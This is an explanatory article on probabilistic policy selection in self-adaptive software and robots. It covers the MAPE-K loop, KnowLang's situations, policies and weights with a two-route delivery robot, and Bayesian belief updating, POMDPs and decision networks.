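# Probabilistic policy selection and learning from outcomes in self-adaptive software and robots

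## Self-adaptive systems and the place of probability in them

A self-adaptive system is software, or a machine controlled by software, that changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs. For example, a cloud service may start extra servers when traffic rises. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that abandons its mission and lands because its energy is running low. Self-adaptive systems are designed to keep meeting their goals despite changes that engineers could not determine in advance, such as a different workload, a broken part or new user needs.

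In *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns defines a self-adaptive system as one that, to an outside observer, handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help and, to the engineer, consists of two distinct parts. The managed system does the ordinary work, which for a transport robot means navigating and carrying loads. The adaptation logic, which Weyns calls the "managing system", observes the managed system and its environment and decides how to change the managed system's behaviour. For example, it might switch the robot to another navigation strategy so that the robot still finishes enough jobs in the time allowed.

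Ordinary programs also handle problems internally, for example with exception handlers, which run when an operation fails. The designers of Rainbow, an early reusable framework for adaptation, argued that a separate adaptation logic works better because engineers can analyse, modify and reuse it without changing the application. The argument is plausible, though Weyns notes that ten years passed before anyone produced empirical evidence for it.

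### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

The standard reference design for the adaptation logic came from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, its senior vice president of research, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In a manifesto that October, IBM warned that software had become too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) then described an architecture in which an "autonomic manager" monitors a managed element, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. This loop is usually called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

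A website under rising load illustrates one pass through the adaptation loop. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) describes an auction site whose adaptation logic can add or remove servers, though a new server takes time to start. The logic can also adjust a "dimmer", a setting between 0 and 1 that governs how much optional content, such as recommendations of related products, each page includes. In *POLARIS*, Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar site whose average response time should stay below 750 milliseconds.

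The monitor step collects measurements from the running site and writes them into the shared knowledge. Suppose the average response time has reached 900 milliseconds. The analyse step compares this figure with the limit and finds that the site needs to adapt. The plan step then chooses a response. In the simplest systems, according to *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021), this means choosing an action when some condition holds. Here, a fixed rule sets the dimmer to 70%. The execute step sends the web server the commands for this change, and the pages get lighter.

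Then the loop runs again. The site is stable but shows less optional content than its owners would like, so the planner searches for a way to restore it. The stored history shows that high server load caused the spike, so the planner simulates adding one more server. The simulation predicts a response time safely under 750 milliseconds with the dimmer back at 1, which justifies adding the server.

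The 70% rule is reactive, because it fires only after the site has broken its limit. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with proactive adaptation, in which the analyse step forecasts the environment and the system's future state so that the system can adapt before the violation. Forecasting takes extra computation and complicates the logic. It is worthwhile where a violation would be very damaging or where an adaptation takes a long time to have its effect, as when a server is slow to start. It also brings in probability, since next minute's traffic cannot be predicted with certainty. In the example from Pandey and colleagues, the simulation returns a probability distribution over the next state.

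### Situations, policies and rewards

The website's rule linked one condition to one action. Many systems have several prepared responses to the same condition and must choose among them. KnowLang, a specification language from the Irish software research centre Lero, represents this arrangement explicitly. *Knowledge Representation for Self-Adaptive Behavior* (Vassev, Hinchey and Gaudin, 2012) illustrates it with a robot that carries items from point A to point B by either of two routes.

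A situation is a recognised condition of the system and its surroundings that calls for a response, such as the robot standing at A with a load. An action is a single thing the system can do, such as driving forward or releasing its gripper. A goal is a desired change from one state to another, here from being at A to being at B. A policy is a prepared way of responding to situations, with a goal, conditions and associated actions. "Go to B via route one" and "go to B via route two" are two policies for the same situation. A reward is the score an outcome receives, in the simplest case 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure.

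The word "policy" has other meanings in related literature. Kephart and Chess use it for the goals and constraints that human administrators give the system. In decision theory, it means a rule that assigns an action to every possible state.

### Three numbers that share one name

When the loaded robot is at A, at least three different numbers could be relevant to its next move, and writers on the subject often call all of them probabilities.

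A belief is a probability that the world is in a given state. If the robot's distance scanner returns a noisy reading from the entrance of route one, the adaptation logic might hold a belief of 0.3 that the route is blocked. A new reading can change that belief even if the robot hasn't moved.

A success estimate is the estimated probability that a policy reaches its goal in a given situation. If 45 of the last 50 trips by route one ended at B, a natural estimate is 45/50, or 0.9. This method needs a record of attempts, so it cannot give an estimate for a policy that the robot has never tried.

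A selection weight ranks a policy for a situation or sets how often the system chooses it. A designer might give route one a weight of 0.9 and route two a weight of 0.1 because route one is shorter. These weights reflect the designer's preference and could be sensible even if both routes succeeded equally often.

Selection weights that serve as shares of the choices must add up to 1, but success estimates need not, because each estimate is for a separate policy. Suppose that route one succeeds on 95% of trips and route two on 90%. These estimates add up to 1.85, and dividing each by 1.85 gives selection weights of about 0.51 and 0.49. Anyone who then read 0.51 as route one's chance of a successful delivery would wrongly conclude that it fails about half the time.

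A robot can also combine its beliefs with its success estimates to calculate the chance of success on a particular trip, without changing its selection weight. Suppose route one works on 98% of trips when it is clear and on 5% when something blocks it. If the robot's belief in a blockage is 0.3, the chance of success on this trip is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.70. A robot that considers only its selection weight of 0.9 does not account for the possible blockage.

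The five-page KnowLang paper from 2012 uses all three meanings. Vassev and colleagues write of "degrees of belief" in the truth of statements, a "success probability" that the system computes from its record of past actions, and a "probabilistic belief rate" that determines which route the robot takes. The belief rate starts at 0.9 for route one and 0.1 for route two because route one is shorter, so it is a selection weight despite its name. But the same example also attaches 0.9 to the only policy listed for the situation "route one is blocked", which is to turn back and take route two. A sole candidate would have a selection weight of 1, so this 0.9 seems more like an estimate of success or a designer's confidence. The abstract of Hinchey and Vassev (2023), in *KnowLang*, still describes the language's probabilities as degrees of belief.

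### Repeated choices with unknown payoffs

Decision theory has two standard models for a system that must choose repeatedly and can learn from the results. The simpler one is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several machines with unknown average payoffs, picks one each turn, sees what it pays and tries to collect as much as possible over many turns. The robot's choice between two routes is a bandit problem with two machines, provided that each choice doesn't affect later conditions.

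The difficulty is that each turn reveals only the payoff of the chosen machine. If the robot takes route one every day, it has no records of route two, and a weight of 0.1 that a designer set before the first trip may go untested for years. Exploration means trying an option that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. On most such trips the robot will probably do worse than it could have done, and with a real load on a real floor, exploration can also cause damage.

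A Markov decision process drops the assumption that choices leave the future alone. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such step. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, signals that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

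r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot's battery shows why the distinction matters. Suppose route one has a steep ramp. A delivery by that route is quick and earns 10 points, but it drains the battery so much that the next trip fails and earns nothing. Route two earns 7 points and leaves enough charge for another delivery worth 7. Route one is better for a single trip. Over two trips with γ = 0.9, however, starting with route one yields 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, while taking route two twice yields 7 + 0.9 × 7 = 13.3. A system that scores each trip separately attributes the failure to the second trip, although the first trip caused it.

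Both models assume that the system can determine its current state. When its sensors are not sufficient for this, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which replaces the known state with a belief, a probability distribution over possible states.

### Why designers let the numbers change

Before deployment, engineers have historical data and expert judgement. Once the system is running, it also produces its own data, as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) points out, and these data come from its actual site and users. Weyns describes a remote-care application in which experts first estimated how often each branch of the workflow would occur, and the monitor revises these estimates from observed behaviour. The adaptation logic uses the revised model to find configurations in which the probability of an alarm ever failing is less than 0.13. If the estimates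 are poor, it could accept a configuration that exceeds this limit in practice.

Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, call a self-adaptive system "partially completed" at release, with some of its configuration left open until conditions are known. They surveyed 51 researchers in the field, and 36 of them (71%) rejected the view that such systems can handle only the changes their engineers anticipated. Because the respondents build these systems, the survey is better evidence of the field's confidence than of how well the systems work.

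Self-adaptive systems began to use learning fairly late. Research on adapting software through an explicit model of its architecture goes back to about 1998, and for years afterwards people wrote most of the adaptation rules. In *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021) searched the literature from 2003 onwards for systems that combine machine learning with a MAPE loop. They kept 109 papers, none from before 2007 and 72% from 2015 to 2019. The most common use of learning, in 36 papers, was to update the adaptation rules or policies. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve choices from rewards and usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, appeared in 31.

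Language models have since expanded what self-adaptive systems can change. Pandey and colleagues use language-model agents to plan adaptations and revise the system's policies from its long-term history. In *Exo* (2026), agents rewrite their own harness during a task. The harness is the software that surrounds a language model and connects it to its tools.

### The system that runs next month

Letting the weights change makes the system harder to certify. Suppose the robot always takes the route with the higher weight, and it hits something on 1 trip in 1,000 by route one and 10 in 1,000 by route two. Inspectors test it with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, see it use route one, and approve it at 1 collision per 1,000 trips. Over the following month, route one is often blocked and the weights move to 0.4 and 0.6, the values that Vassev and colleagues use to illustrate the shift. The robot now takes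 route two and collides ten times as often, although nobody has changed the code. Each policy may still behave as it did in testing, but the inspectors' figure no longer applies because it depended on which policy the robot would choose. Freezing the weights would keep the figure valid, but the robot would then keep choosing route one even when it was blocked.

In *Modeling Self-adaptation*, Vassev specified how a self-driving car with a flat tyre should behave near a crosswalk. The designer initially gave the highest weight, 0.5, to the sequence of denying further speeding, steering right and then stopping. After simulated runs with feedback, a sequence that had started with the lowest weight, 0.2, ranked first. In that sequence, the car steers right, stops, and only then denies further speeding. Vassev counts this as a success because the simulation identified the safest order. But the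 program recalculates its weights after every action, on the road as well as in the simulator, and Vassev lists proving that adaptation will not add hazards as one of the field's biggest concerns.

In 2003, Kephart and Chess expected testing to be difficult because it would be virtually impossible to build test environments as large and complex as the real ones. Changing weights add a second problem, because even a perfect test environment would examine only the version of the system that existed at the time of the test. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) warns that the negative side effects of individual adaptations may accumulate until a system gradually diverges from its goals. Researchers have given such long-term effects little attention. Of the 109 papers that Gheibi and colleagues reviewed, only 21 discussed open challenges, and just three of those named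 the effect of learning on adaptation decisions over time.

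## Writing down situations, policies and their weights: the KnowLang scheme

Engineers who want to test or approve a system with changing weights first need to know what each weight refers to and what makes it change. KnowLang is a useful case because most parts of its scheme have published definitions. It came out of ASCENS (Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles), a research project under the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme that developed methods for building swarms of cooperating, self-aware components. The project's case studies were a swarm of robots, electric cars that compete for roads and parking spaces, and a cloud platform that runs on computers contributed by individuals and universities.

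KnowLang keeps what the system knows in a knowledge base, separate from the program that controls the robot or servers. Vassev and colleagues concede that this can slow the system considerably, because it must look up facts as it runs, and that many developers doubt the benefit. They reply that building the knowledge into ordinary code suits a fixed set of tasks, but a robot in the physical world meets tasks that nobody could list in advance. Their own example illustrates this poorly, since its designers wrote both routes and the detour beforehand. A more practical benefit is that weights are stored under their own names, so an inspector can read and log them.

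### The five definitions

The scheme rests on five definitions, given here in simplified notation. Square brackets mark optional parts.

| Piece | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | s := a Boolean expression over the ontology | the robot is at A and loaded |
| Goal | g := ⟨⇒ s′⟩ or ⟨s ⇒ s′⟩ | from "loaded at A" to "at B" |
| Situation | si := ⟨s, past actions, [past events], possible actions⟩ | loaded at A, having just picked up the items |
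| Policy | π := ⟨g, situations, [relations], conditions N, actions A, map(N, A, [Z])⟩ | go to B via route one |
| Relation | r := ⟨si, [name], [Z], π⟩ | "loaded at A" calls for route one, with weight 0.9 |

An ontology is a structured vocabulary of the things in the system's world, their properties and the links between them. A state is a true-or-false condition expressed in that vocabulary. In the electric-car example from Hinchey and Vassev, a vehicle is in the state "is moving" when its speed is above zero. A journey is in the state "arrived on time" when the car has reached the end of its route within the planned time.

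Such expressions are precise, but they can still be wrong. In *Modeling Swarm Robotics with KnowLang*, Vassev and Hinchey describe robots that rescue victims from an area with dangerous radiation. They explain that a robot is operational when its battery is not low and it is not damaged, but the printed expression has the word NOT twice before "damaged". Read literally, it counts only a damaged robot as operational. The test for debris near the robot instead measures how far the victim is from the robots' base. These are probably slips in preparing the paper, but a reasoner would apply the expressions as written.

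A goal can optionally name a starting state. The electric car's goal "low route traffic", for example, starts from heavy traffic and ends in light traffic. Naming the starting state restricts the goal, but it also allows a quick check of whether a policy is feasible, because the policy's goal must start from the state that defines the situation.

A situation adds history to a state. A robot that has just picked up its load at A and one that has just returned to A from a blocked route are in the same state, but a designer can treat them as being in different situations. In the crosswalk paper, Vassev defines a situation in terms of sequences of actions, so their order matters, whereas the 2023 chapter uses a set of actions, which loses the order.

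### Two places for weights

The optional Z in the table is a probability distribution that appears in two places. On a relation, it ranks the policies that could respond to a situation, and inside a policy, it ranks the possible action sequences under a given condition. A system can therefore learn to prefer another policy or to carry out the same policy differently.

The radiation policy from the rescue example illustrates the second kind. If the victim is too heavy to lift and there is debris nearby, the robot can drag the victim away (0.6) or build a protective wall from the debris (0.4). If the robot can lift the victim, it can carry (0.6) or drag (0.4) them. The weights compare only options that share a condition, so each pair adds up to 1, and the 0.6 for dragging a heavy victim does not apply to a light one.

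Learning changes the weights but not the conditions. In *Reasoning on Data Streams*, Bicocchi, Vassev and colleagues specify a surveillance drone that can search for an area of interest in lines (weight 0.6) or in a spiral (0.4). Both options require the drone's remaining flying time to exceed the time it needs to return to base. When the battery runs too low, neither search is available, whatever the drone has learned. A designer who wants a precaution to survive learning should therefore write it as a condition. KnowLang also has constraints, Boolean expressions that can forbid particular actions, although Hinchey and Vassev do not include one in their electric-car listings.

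The set of situations that trigger a policy can change, as well as the weights. Vassev and colleagues describe this set as open-ended and allow the system itself to add or remove situations. An inspector who recorded only the weights could miss when a policy began to respond to a situation for which nobody had tested it.

Designers still have to decide which policies to write. In *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang*, Vassev (2015) starts from the system's ordinary goals and identifies what could get in the way of each one. Each threat leads to an extra objective, which designers then express as a policy. On the cloud platform, for example, a computer running users' applications may fail, so the system needs a policy that makes those applications available on another computer. Slow communication within a group of computers leads to two objectives, bringing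 in more computers or shifting less work between the existing ones. Since both address the same problem, weights would be a natural way to choose between them.

### One pass of the reasoner

The KnowLang Reasoner applies these definitions while the system runs. It is a component of the host system and communicates with it through two kinds of operator. The host uses TELL operators to supply information, which according to *Knowledge-based self-adaptation* (2013) includes errors, executed actions and new sensor data. It uses ASK operators to request conclusions about its current state and, ideally, a model of how to behave. The electric car from the 2023 chapter is a full example of one pass.

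The pass begins when a software driver reads the traffic level on the current road from a sensor. The knowledge base labels this number with a "metric", a named concept that stands for a class of sensor. The reasoner then re-evaluates the states, as it does on every pass. If the traffic is now heavy enough, the state "in high traffic" becomes true. That state defines the situation "route traffic increased", so the situation takes effect.

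Next, the reasoner looks for policies related to this situation. If there are several, the weights on the relations help it choose among them. The example has only one, "reduce route traffic", so its relation needs no weight. The reasoner then checks the policy's conditions. If the car is between the start and the end of its route, two action sequences are available. The car can take an alternative road immediately (0.7), or recompute the roads and then take an alternative (0.3). The reasoner selects the first, and the host system runs the program routine linked to that action.

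After each action is executed, the reasoner records it and recalculates the weights based on the outcome. If the alternative road did not bring the car into light traffic, the weights shift towards recomputing the roads first, and the car may do that the next time it applies the policy.

An inconsistency in the listing could block this shift. The only possible action listed for the situation is taking an alternative road, but the second sequence begins with recomputing the roads. If the reasoner strictly enforced the list of possible actions, it could never use the second sequence, however high its weight rose. The published definitions do not specify whether the list of possible actions or the sequence takes precedence.

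Sceptical developers worry about the time it takes to evaluate so many states on every pass. KnowLang reduces this time with "contexts", which temporarily hide details that do not matter for the current task. For example, a robot may need to reason about each wheel when it diagnoses its drive system, but not when it chooses a route.

Designers can also leave the action sequence open with an operator called GENERATE_NEXT_ACTIONS, which makes the reasoner assemble a sequence from the system's predefined actions. According to Hinchey and Vassev, a reward function works out which states could follow each action and gives the action a number that depends on the current state and the goals. It estimates the probabilities from past experience with a discrete-time Markov chain, which models step-by-step moves between states and gives each move a probability. The reasoner then looks for the sequence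 with the highest total reward, even if another sequence has a better first step. It uses the Bellman optimality principle, which holds that after the first step of an optimal sequence, the remaining steps are optimal from the state reached. Such planning would handle the robot with the steep ramp, whose quick first delivery drained the battery for the second. But the chapter describes the reward function only in words and refers to a 2012 ASCENS report for more.

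### The two-route robot in full

The robot in the delivery example is a marXbot, a modular research robot with two wheels, a gripper and a distance scanner. The scanner gives noisy readings and reaches only 1.5 metres, so the robot at A has to drive along route one to find an obstacle further ahead.

Vassev and colleagues give the robot two situations, "loaded at A" and "route one is blocked", and three policies. It can go to B by route one, go to B by route two, or turn back to A and then take route two. They show the weights at three stages.

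| Relation | At first | After a blocked trip | After continued blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded at A → take route one | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loaded at A → take route two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Route one is blocked → turn back, then take route two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At first, the loaded robot compares the weights of route one (0.9) and route two (0.1) and sets off along route one. It repeats this choice on every trip while route one stays clear. When it meets an obstacle, the situation "route one is blocked" takes effect and triggers the third policy, so the robot drives back to A and delivers its load by route two. The failure lowers route one's weight to 0.8, and the success raises route two's weight to 0.2.

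On the next trip, route one still has the higher weight, 0.8 against 0.2, so the robot tries it again. This is sensible if somebody has removed the obstacle, but otherwise the robot wastes another drive there and back. If the blockage continues, the weights eventually reach 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot tries route two first. The numbers are illustrative, and Vassev and colleagues report no runs of a real or simulated robot that produced them.

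Because the third policy names route two explicitly, it keeps the robot from returning to the obstacle. When the robot gets back to A, it is again loaded and at A, and route one still has the higher weight of 0.8. If it chose by weight alone, it would drive back to the obstacle, and it would keep doing so until route two had the higher weight. A designer could also use the history in the definition of a situation, and treat "loaded at A after turning back" as a separate situation with its own weights.

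The third row of the table never changes, although the detour has succeeded at least once by the second stage. This suggests that the row's 0.9 is not an estimate of how often the detour works, since a success should normally raise such an estimate.

After the switch, the robot no longer drives along route one, so it cannot discover for itself that the route is clear again. Vassev and colleagues mention that its preference could change back if route two becomes blocked or if the robot receives a message that route one is free of obstacles. If neither happens, the robot could take the longer route indefinitely.

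### What the scheme leaves open

The largest gap is that none of the four publications gives a formula for recalculating the weights. Vassev and colleagues state that failure lowers a weight and success raises it. Vassev and Hinchey write that the recalculation depends on the consequences of the action, and the crosswalk paper and the 2023 chapter repeat this.

The choice of formula affects how the robot behaves. One possible rule moves 0.1 from route one to route two after each blocked trip. The weights then go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 after one blocked trip, and reach 0.4 and 0.6 after five, when route two first has the higher weight. A second rule treats the initial weights as nine past successes for route one and one for route two, adds each new success and divides by the total. After one blocked trip the weights are 9/11 and 2/11, which also round to 0.8 and 0.2. But route two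 has the higher weight only after nine blocked trips, at 10/19 to 9/19. After eleven, the weights round to 0.4 and 0.6. Both rules match all the published figures for the two routes, but the second sends the robot to the obstacle four more times.

Having weights in two places creates a further problem, because either choice could have caused a failure. Suppose route one has a weight of 0.6 and route two 0.4, and the policy for route one lets the robot drive fast (0.7) or slowly (0.3). The robot drives fast along route one and drops its load. If the reasoner attributes the failure to the speed, the robot will drive slowly next time. If it attributes the failure to the route, the robot will switch to route two, even though driving slowly along route one might have worked. Vassev and Hinchey have the reasoner recalculate the weights at both levels but do not explain how much of a failure to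 attribute to each.

The 2012 paper is ambiguous about what the numbers mean, and so is the electric-car example, where Hinchey and Vassev call the same 0.7 both the designer's belief and the designer's preference. The difference between a success estimate and a selection weight matters when every option fails. If a flood blocks both routes, two success estimates can both fall towards zero, which would give the robot a reason to stop trying. Two weights that must add up to 1 cannot both fall, and might settle at 0.5 each, as they would for two equally reliable routes. The designer would have to add a separate situation, such as "both routes are blocked", with its own policy.

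Z also doesn't represent uncertainty about which situation the robot is in. The knowledge base treats "route one is blocked" as either true or false, while the scanner's noisy reading might justify a belief of only 0.3. KnowLang can represent such beliefs elsewhere. Hinchey and Vassev explain that relations with probabilities form a Bayesian network, a graph that links uncertain facts by conditional probabilities. But a situation takes effect only when its states evaluate as true, so the 0.3 must be converted to true or false before the reasoner can compare policies. In the drone built by Bicocchi and colleagues, separate classifiers do this and pass labels such as "people" or "no people" to the reasoner.

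An error at that step can also corrupt the weights. Suppose the scanner wrongly reports an obstacle on route one. The robot turns back, and the reasoner lowers the route's weight for a failure that the scanner caused. After enough false alarms, the robot will stop using a good route, and the recorded failures will appear to justify that decision.

### The crosswalk test

The crosswalk case is the only one of these KnowLang examples in which feedback changed the order of the weights in a running reasoner. One of the self-driving car's action sequences started with a weight of 0.2 and overtook one that started at 0.5. The car's weights rank action sequences within a single policy, while the delivery robot's weights rank whole policies.

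The test used an early version of a test bed at Lero. In the planned version, one part would simulate hundreds of adaptive entities on each of several connected machines, and another would use physical robots with GPS and plug-in sensors such as smoke detectors and barometers.

In the reported test, however, the host program only ran the reasoner. The experimenters entered simulated conditions through a command line: a nearby crosswalk, a flat tyre, and later rain, snow or ice. They also supplied the feedback on how the actions had turned out.

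The change of order shows that the reasoner can overturn a designer's initial ranking, as it is meant to. It is much weaker evidence for Vassev's conclusion that the winning sequence is the safest. Vassev does not describe a model of the car's motion or a rule for judging whether a sequence had worked, so the ranking could be only as good as the feedback the experimenters chose to give. The winning order is also puzzling, because the car denies further speeding only after it has stopped. There may be a good reason, but Vassev does not give one.

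Vassev does not report the number of runs, the final weights or the rate of errors or collisions, and does not compare the reasoner with any other method. A comparison would not have been difficult, because three actions can occur in only six orders, and a simulator with a realistic model of the car could run each order a thousand times and count the collisions. The reasoner's learning would be worthwhile only if it found the best order in fewer trials, or with fewer collisions, than this exhaustive test.

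### How much safety Vassev expects

The crosswalk paper states that 100% safety is not possible, even with this kind of learning, citing Vassev (2016). *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)*, the work cited, argues that formal methods can help engineers build safer AI. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it has certain properties.

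In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser asked how much confidence formal methods add. Vassev replied that they complement testing and do not replace it. Engineers can make mistakes when they translate a safety requirement into formal terms, and a proof about the wrong requirement offers little protection. The doubled NOT in the rescue robots' specification is a small example of such a mistake. Vassev thinks formal methods still help because they expose flaws before anyone builds the system, improve the requirements and let engineers generate test cases automatically.

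Vassev's intuition was that these benefits together might produce a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". He gave no calculation for the figure and didn't say what it was a percentage of. Muehlhauser had asked about a space probe's chance of completing its mission, for which 99% would be excellent. If 99% of car trips were safe, someone who makes 500 trips a year would have about five unsafe ones.

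In the interview, Vassev also proposes protecting pedestrians from self-driving cars by identifying critical situations in advance, describing them formally and attaching a protective behaviour to each. For example, the car would automatically slow to 20 miles per hour near a school. An engineer can state such a rule exactly and try to prove that the software obeys it. The crosswalk policy is harder to verify because the order of its actions depends on feedback the car has not yet received.

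Vassev accepts weaker guarantees where complete proofs are infeasible. He told Muehlhauser that logical deduction can prove only simple safety properties, while probabilistic methods can handle more complex ones but give less confidence. The crosswalk paper adds that model checking can't cover behaviour that nobody foresaw, and proposes testing the system under randomly generated conditions instead. As of 2023, Hinchey and Vassev still listed further development of the reasoner and a test bed for checking KnowLang models as future work.

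## Recognising the situation under uncertainty

In KnowLang, a situation is either true or false, but noisy sensor readings seldom justify that certainty. A system can instead keep a probability distribution over the possible situations, update it after each reading, and use the whole distribution to choose a policy. For the delivery robot, one number is enough to represent this distribution, the probability it assigns to route one being blocked.

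### One reading from an imperfect sensor

Suppose route one is blocked on 20% of trips. A sensor reports a block with probability 0.9 if there is one and with probability 0.1 if there is not. Over 100 typical trips, it correctly reports 18 of the 20 blocks and raises 8 false alarms on the 80 trips when the route is clear. After a report, the robot should therefore believe the route is blocked with probability 18/26, or about 0.69. This is lower than 0.9 because the route is usually clear, so the sensor has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to detect a block.

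Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any situation s and reading z:

P(s | z) = P(z | s) P(s) / Σ P(z | s′) P(s′)

Here P(s) is the belief before the reading and P(z | s) is the probability of getting that reading in situation s. The denominator adds up the same product for every listed situation s′, so that the new beliefs sum to 1. If the robot's sensor reports a block, the belief that there is one rises from 0.2 to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If the sensor reports no block, the belief falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

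A second report would raise the belief from 0.69 to 0.95, but only if the sensor's errors are independent. If a shiny patch of floor caused the first report, it will probably cause the second one too, so the robot learns very little from the extra reading.

### Why the most probable situation can mislead

Route one takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 30 if it is blocked, while route two always takes 18. If the robot believes that route one is blocked with probability p, the expected time by that route is 10(1 − p) + 30p, or 10 + 20p minutes. This exceeds 18 when p is above 0.4. When p is 0.69, route one would take 23.8 minutes on average, so the robot should take route two.

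A robot that acted on the most probable situation would make the same choice here, but it would choose the slower route on average whenever its belief that route one was blocked was between 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose blocks occur on only one trip in 12, so that the belief after a report is 0.45. "Clear" is still the more probable situation, so this robot takes route one and needs 19 minutes on average, one more than by route two. The loss grows with the length of a blocked trip. If a blocked trip took 90 minutes, route two would be better at any belief above 0.1, and route one would take 46 minutes on average at a belief of 0.45.

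Different decisions also need different thresholds. Taking the longer route makes sense above 0.4, but calling a person to clear the corridor might be worthwhile only above 0.8. If a system converts the belief to true or false before it compares policies, it has to use one threshold for both decisions, unless its designer defines a separate situation for each.

All these calculations depend on the sensor's error rates. If its false-alarm rate is really 0.4, a report justifies a belief of only 0.36, and route one is the better choice. Engineers who are unsure of the rate could use the most probable value, but this again ignores the other possible values. Messuti's *Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty using Bayesian Model Averaging and Many Objective Search* combines several models and weights each by the probability that it is correct.

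Averaging over possible false-alarm rates, instead of using only the most likely one, can change the robot's choice. Suppose rates of 0.1 and 0.4 seem equally likely at first. Reports are more common under the higher rate, so one report raises the probability of that rate to 0.66. A robot that used only the higher rate would hold a belief of 0.36 and take route one. Averaging over both rates gives 0.47, which makes route two the better choice. In Messuti's simulated robotics case, averaged models had better precision and recall than logistic models, a standard type of yes-or-no predictor.

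### Beliefs about a changing world

Obstacles come and go, so a belief that was right an hour ago may be wrong now. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes this into account. It adds to the ordinary Markov decision process a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z after action a has led to state s′. In principle, the best action could depend on everything the system has done and observed so far. Storing this history takes a lot of memory, as *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (2025), a survey of drone navigation, points out, and the belief summarises the relevant part of it. After each action and observation, the system calculates a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

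b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, z) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s that the system might have been in, and predicts its state after the action and the passage of time. O then corrects this prediction using the observation, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that between trips, a blocked route clears with probability 0.3 and a clear route becomes blocked with probability 0.05. The robot's belief after the sensor's report was 0.69, so the predicted probability of a block on the next trip is 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50. If the sensor now reports no block, the correction lowers the belief to 0.1 and the robot takes route one.

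If the sensor returns no reading, the belief stays at 0.50 for that trip and falls to about 0.38 for the next. This is below 0.4, so the robot tries route one again. By contrast, the KnowLang robot's weights do not change just because time passes.

A decision rule for a POMDP assigns an action to every belief, and it can favour an action for the information that action provides. Suppose the robot's belief in a block is 0.4, so that both routes take 18 minutes on average, and it could spend one minute driving closer to see whether route one is clear. It would then take the 10-minute trip with probability 0.6 and the 18-minute trip with probability 0.4, for an average of 14.2 minutes including the minute spent checking.

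Some recent designs keep the belief update separate from the component that chooses the action. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a module outside the language model calculates the belief, and the language model only selects actions based on it. Engineers can therefore check the belief without interpreting the model's reasoning. The paper argues that language-model agents perform poorly when they cannot observe everything relevant. It also proves that the combined system is a valid decision rule for the POMDP, although the proof does not guarantee that the language model will choose good actions.

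### Decision networks for a data-mirroring system

Bencomo, Belaggoun and Issarny, in *Dynamic Decision Networks for Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems*, applied belief updating to a system that protects data by keeping copies at separate sites. Its adaptation logic chooses between two ways of connecting the sites. A minimum spanning tree connects all the sites with the fewest links, which keeps costs low. A redundant topology has extra links in case some fail. The system's quality requirements are high reliability, high performance and low cost.

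A dynamic decision network is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the available decisions and the utility of their results, and it repeats this structure for each time step. Experts supply the initial probabilities. In this case, the redundant topology has a 0.95 probability of satisfying the reliability requirement, compared with 0.25 for the tree. The tree is more likely to satisfy the cost requirement, with a probability of 0.75 compared with 0.25, and both have a 0.5 probability of satisfying the performance requirement.

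The experts also assign a utility from 0 to 100 to every combination of topology and satisfied requirements. The network multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results for each topology and picks the topology with the higher total. With the published numbers, and if the three requirements are treated as independent, the redundant topology scores about 35.1 and the tree 30.6. If the redundant topology's reliability figure dropped below about 0.82 and nothing else changed, the tree would score higher.

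A monitor supplies the evidence that changes these probabilities. It checks the design assumption that redundancy keeps the network connected, which counts as false if two or more links fail at once. Bencomo and colleagues scripted a run of eight time steps in which the monitor found the assumption false at step 3 and true again at step 7. The decision network started with the redundant topology, switched to the tree at step 3 and switched back at step 7. In a second test, they also raised the tree's utilities at step 7. The two options then scored almost equally, and the system kept the tree.

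The third test varied the confidence in the monitor. At 0.9 and 0.8, the network made the same switches as in the first test. At 0.4, it used the redundant topology throughout, whatever the monitor reported. Ignoring such a poor monitor is reasonable. If it is right only 40% of the time, whether the assumption is true or false, then a report that the assumption is false is slight evidence that the assumption is true.

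Bencomo and colleagues ran these tests in modelling software, not on a real data-mirroring system. In the first test, a fixed rule to use the tree whenever the monitor finds the assumption false would have made the same switches. Unlike this rule, the decision network can account for changed preferences and an unreliable monitor.

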